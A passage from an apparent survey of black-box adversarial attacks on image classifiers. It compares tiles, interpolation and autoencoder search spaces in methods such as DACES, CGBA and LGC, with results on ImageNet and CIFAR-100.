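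The optimiser may explain the result. With interpolation, the patterns of neighbouring unknowns overlap, whereas tiles never do. In the row of eight pixels, the interpolated patterns of the two middle unknowns have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Diagonal CMA-ES adjusts each unknown separately and can't account for this overlap, so an optimiser that can might give a different result. The grids may also differ in size. The paper's example perturbations use 16 tiles per side but 14 interpolated values per side, which gives 768 unknowns for tiles and 588 for interpolation.

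DACES had the best average of the five attacks, but CGBA was far better on the vision transformer and did worst on ResNet-50. Duwe and colleagues also took the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each picture. These perturbations had an average length of 1.44, which rose to 2.26 when DACES was excluded. No single attack is close to being the best on every picture.

On CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, DACES ran without a reduced search space and did much worse than HopSkipJump on the three convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, its area was 21,000, compared with 5,500 for HopSkipJump. Much of DACES's success on ImageNet may therefore come from the small grid, although the pictures and networks also differed.

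Khine and colleagues adapted CGBA to search through an autoencoder, and called their version LGC. CGBA searches a semicircle between the original picture and the current adversarial example for closer points on the border. LGC follows the same path through the short list of numbers that an autoencoder uses to represent a picture. It decodes the original list and the changed list, and adds only the difference between the two results to the original picture. Errors the autoencoder makes in both results largely cancel, so they add little to the perturbation.

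SSIM measures how similar the adversarial example is to the original by comparing local brightness, contrast and structure, and it equals 1 for identical pictures. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, LGC reached an SSIM of 0.98 after 1,000 queries, CGBA 0.68 and HopSkipJump 0.55. After 10,000 queries, LGC reached 0.997, CGBA 0.89 and HopSkipJump 0.94. On the vision transformer, LGC and the original CGBA were almost equal after 10,000 queries, at 0.996 and 0.993. SSIM tends to penalise grainy noise more than a gradual change of the same length, so it may favour the smoother perturbations that a decoder produces.

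LGC reached 0.96 in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.73 for HopSkipJump. To start a targeted attack, LGC may have to adjust its first list of numbers by gradient descent on the classification loss. If this is the target network's loss, the step requires gradients that a label-only attacker doesn't have.

The paper also argues that adding differences doubles the number of dimensions available to the search. Its proof lets both decoded pictures vary, but in an attack one of them is always the original. The search space for any single picture therefore has no more dimensions than there are numbers in the autoencoder's list.

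### Tiles against the alternatives

The experiments that change only the map don't establish a ranking of the maps. Tiles did better than bilinear interpolation in DACES, and an autoencoder did better than bilinear interpolation in AutoZOOM, but the two attacks differ in their optimiser, the scores available to them and their measure of success. The only direct comparison of an autoencoder with tiles is in the bandit attack of Liu and colleagues, and its baseline is doubtful. Roith and colleagues tested tiles and cosine waves with the same optimisers but different norms.

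A researcher with a copy of the network could answer part of the question without running an attack. They would compute the true gradients for a thousand pictures, then measure the share of the gradients' squared length that each map captures with, say, 2,352 unknowns. For an ℓ2 attack that estimates gradients, the map with the largest share should need the fewest queries. For an ℓ∞ attack, they would instead compute the largest rise in loss that each map allows within the perturbation limit. Tiles could beat other maps on this second measure even if they do worse on the first.
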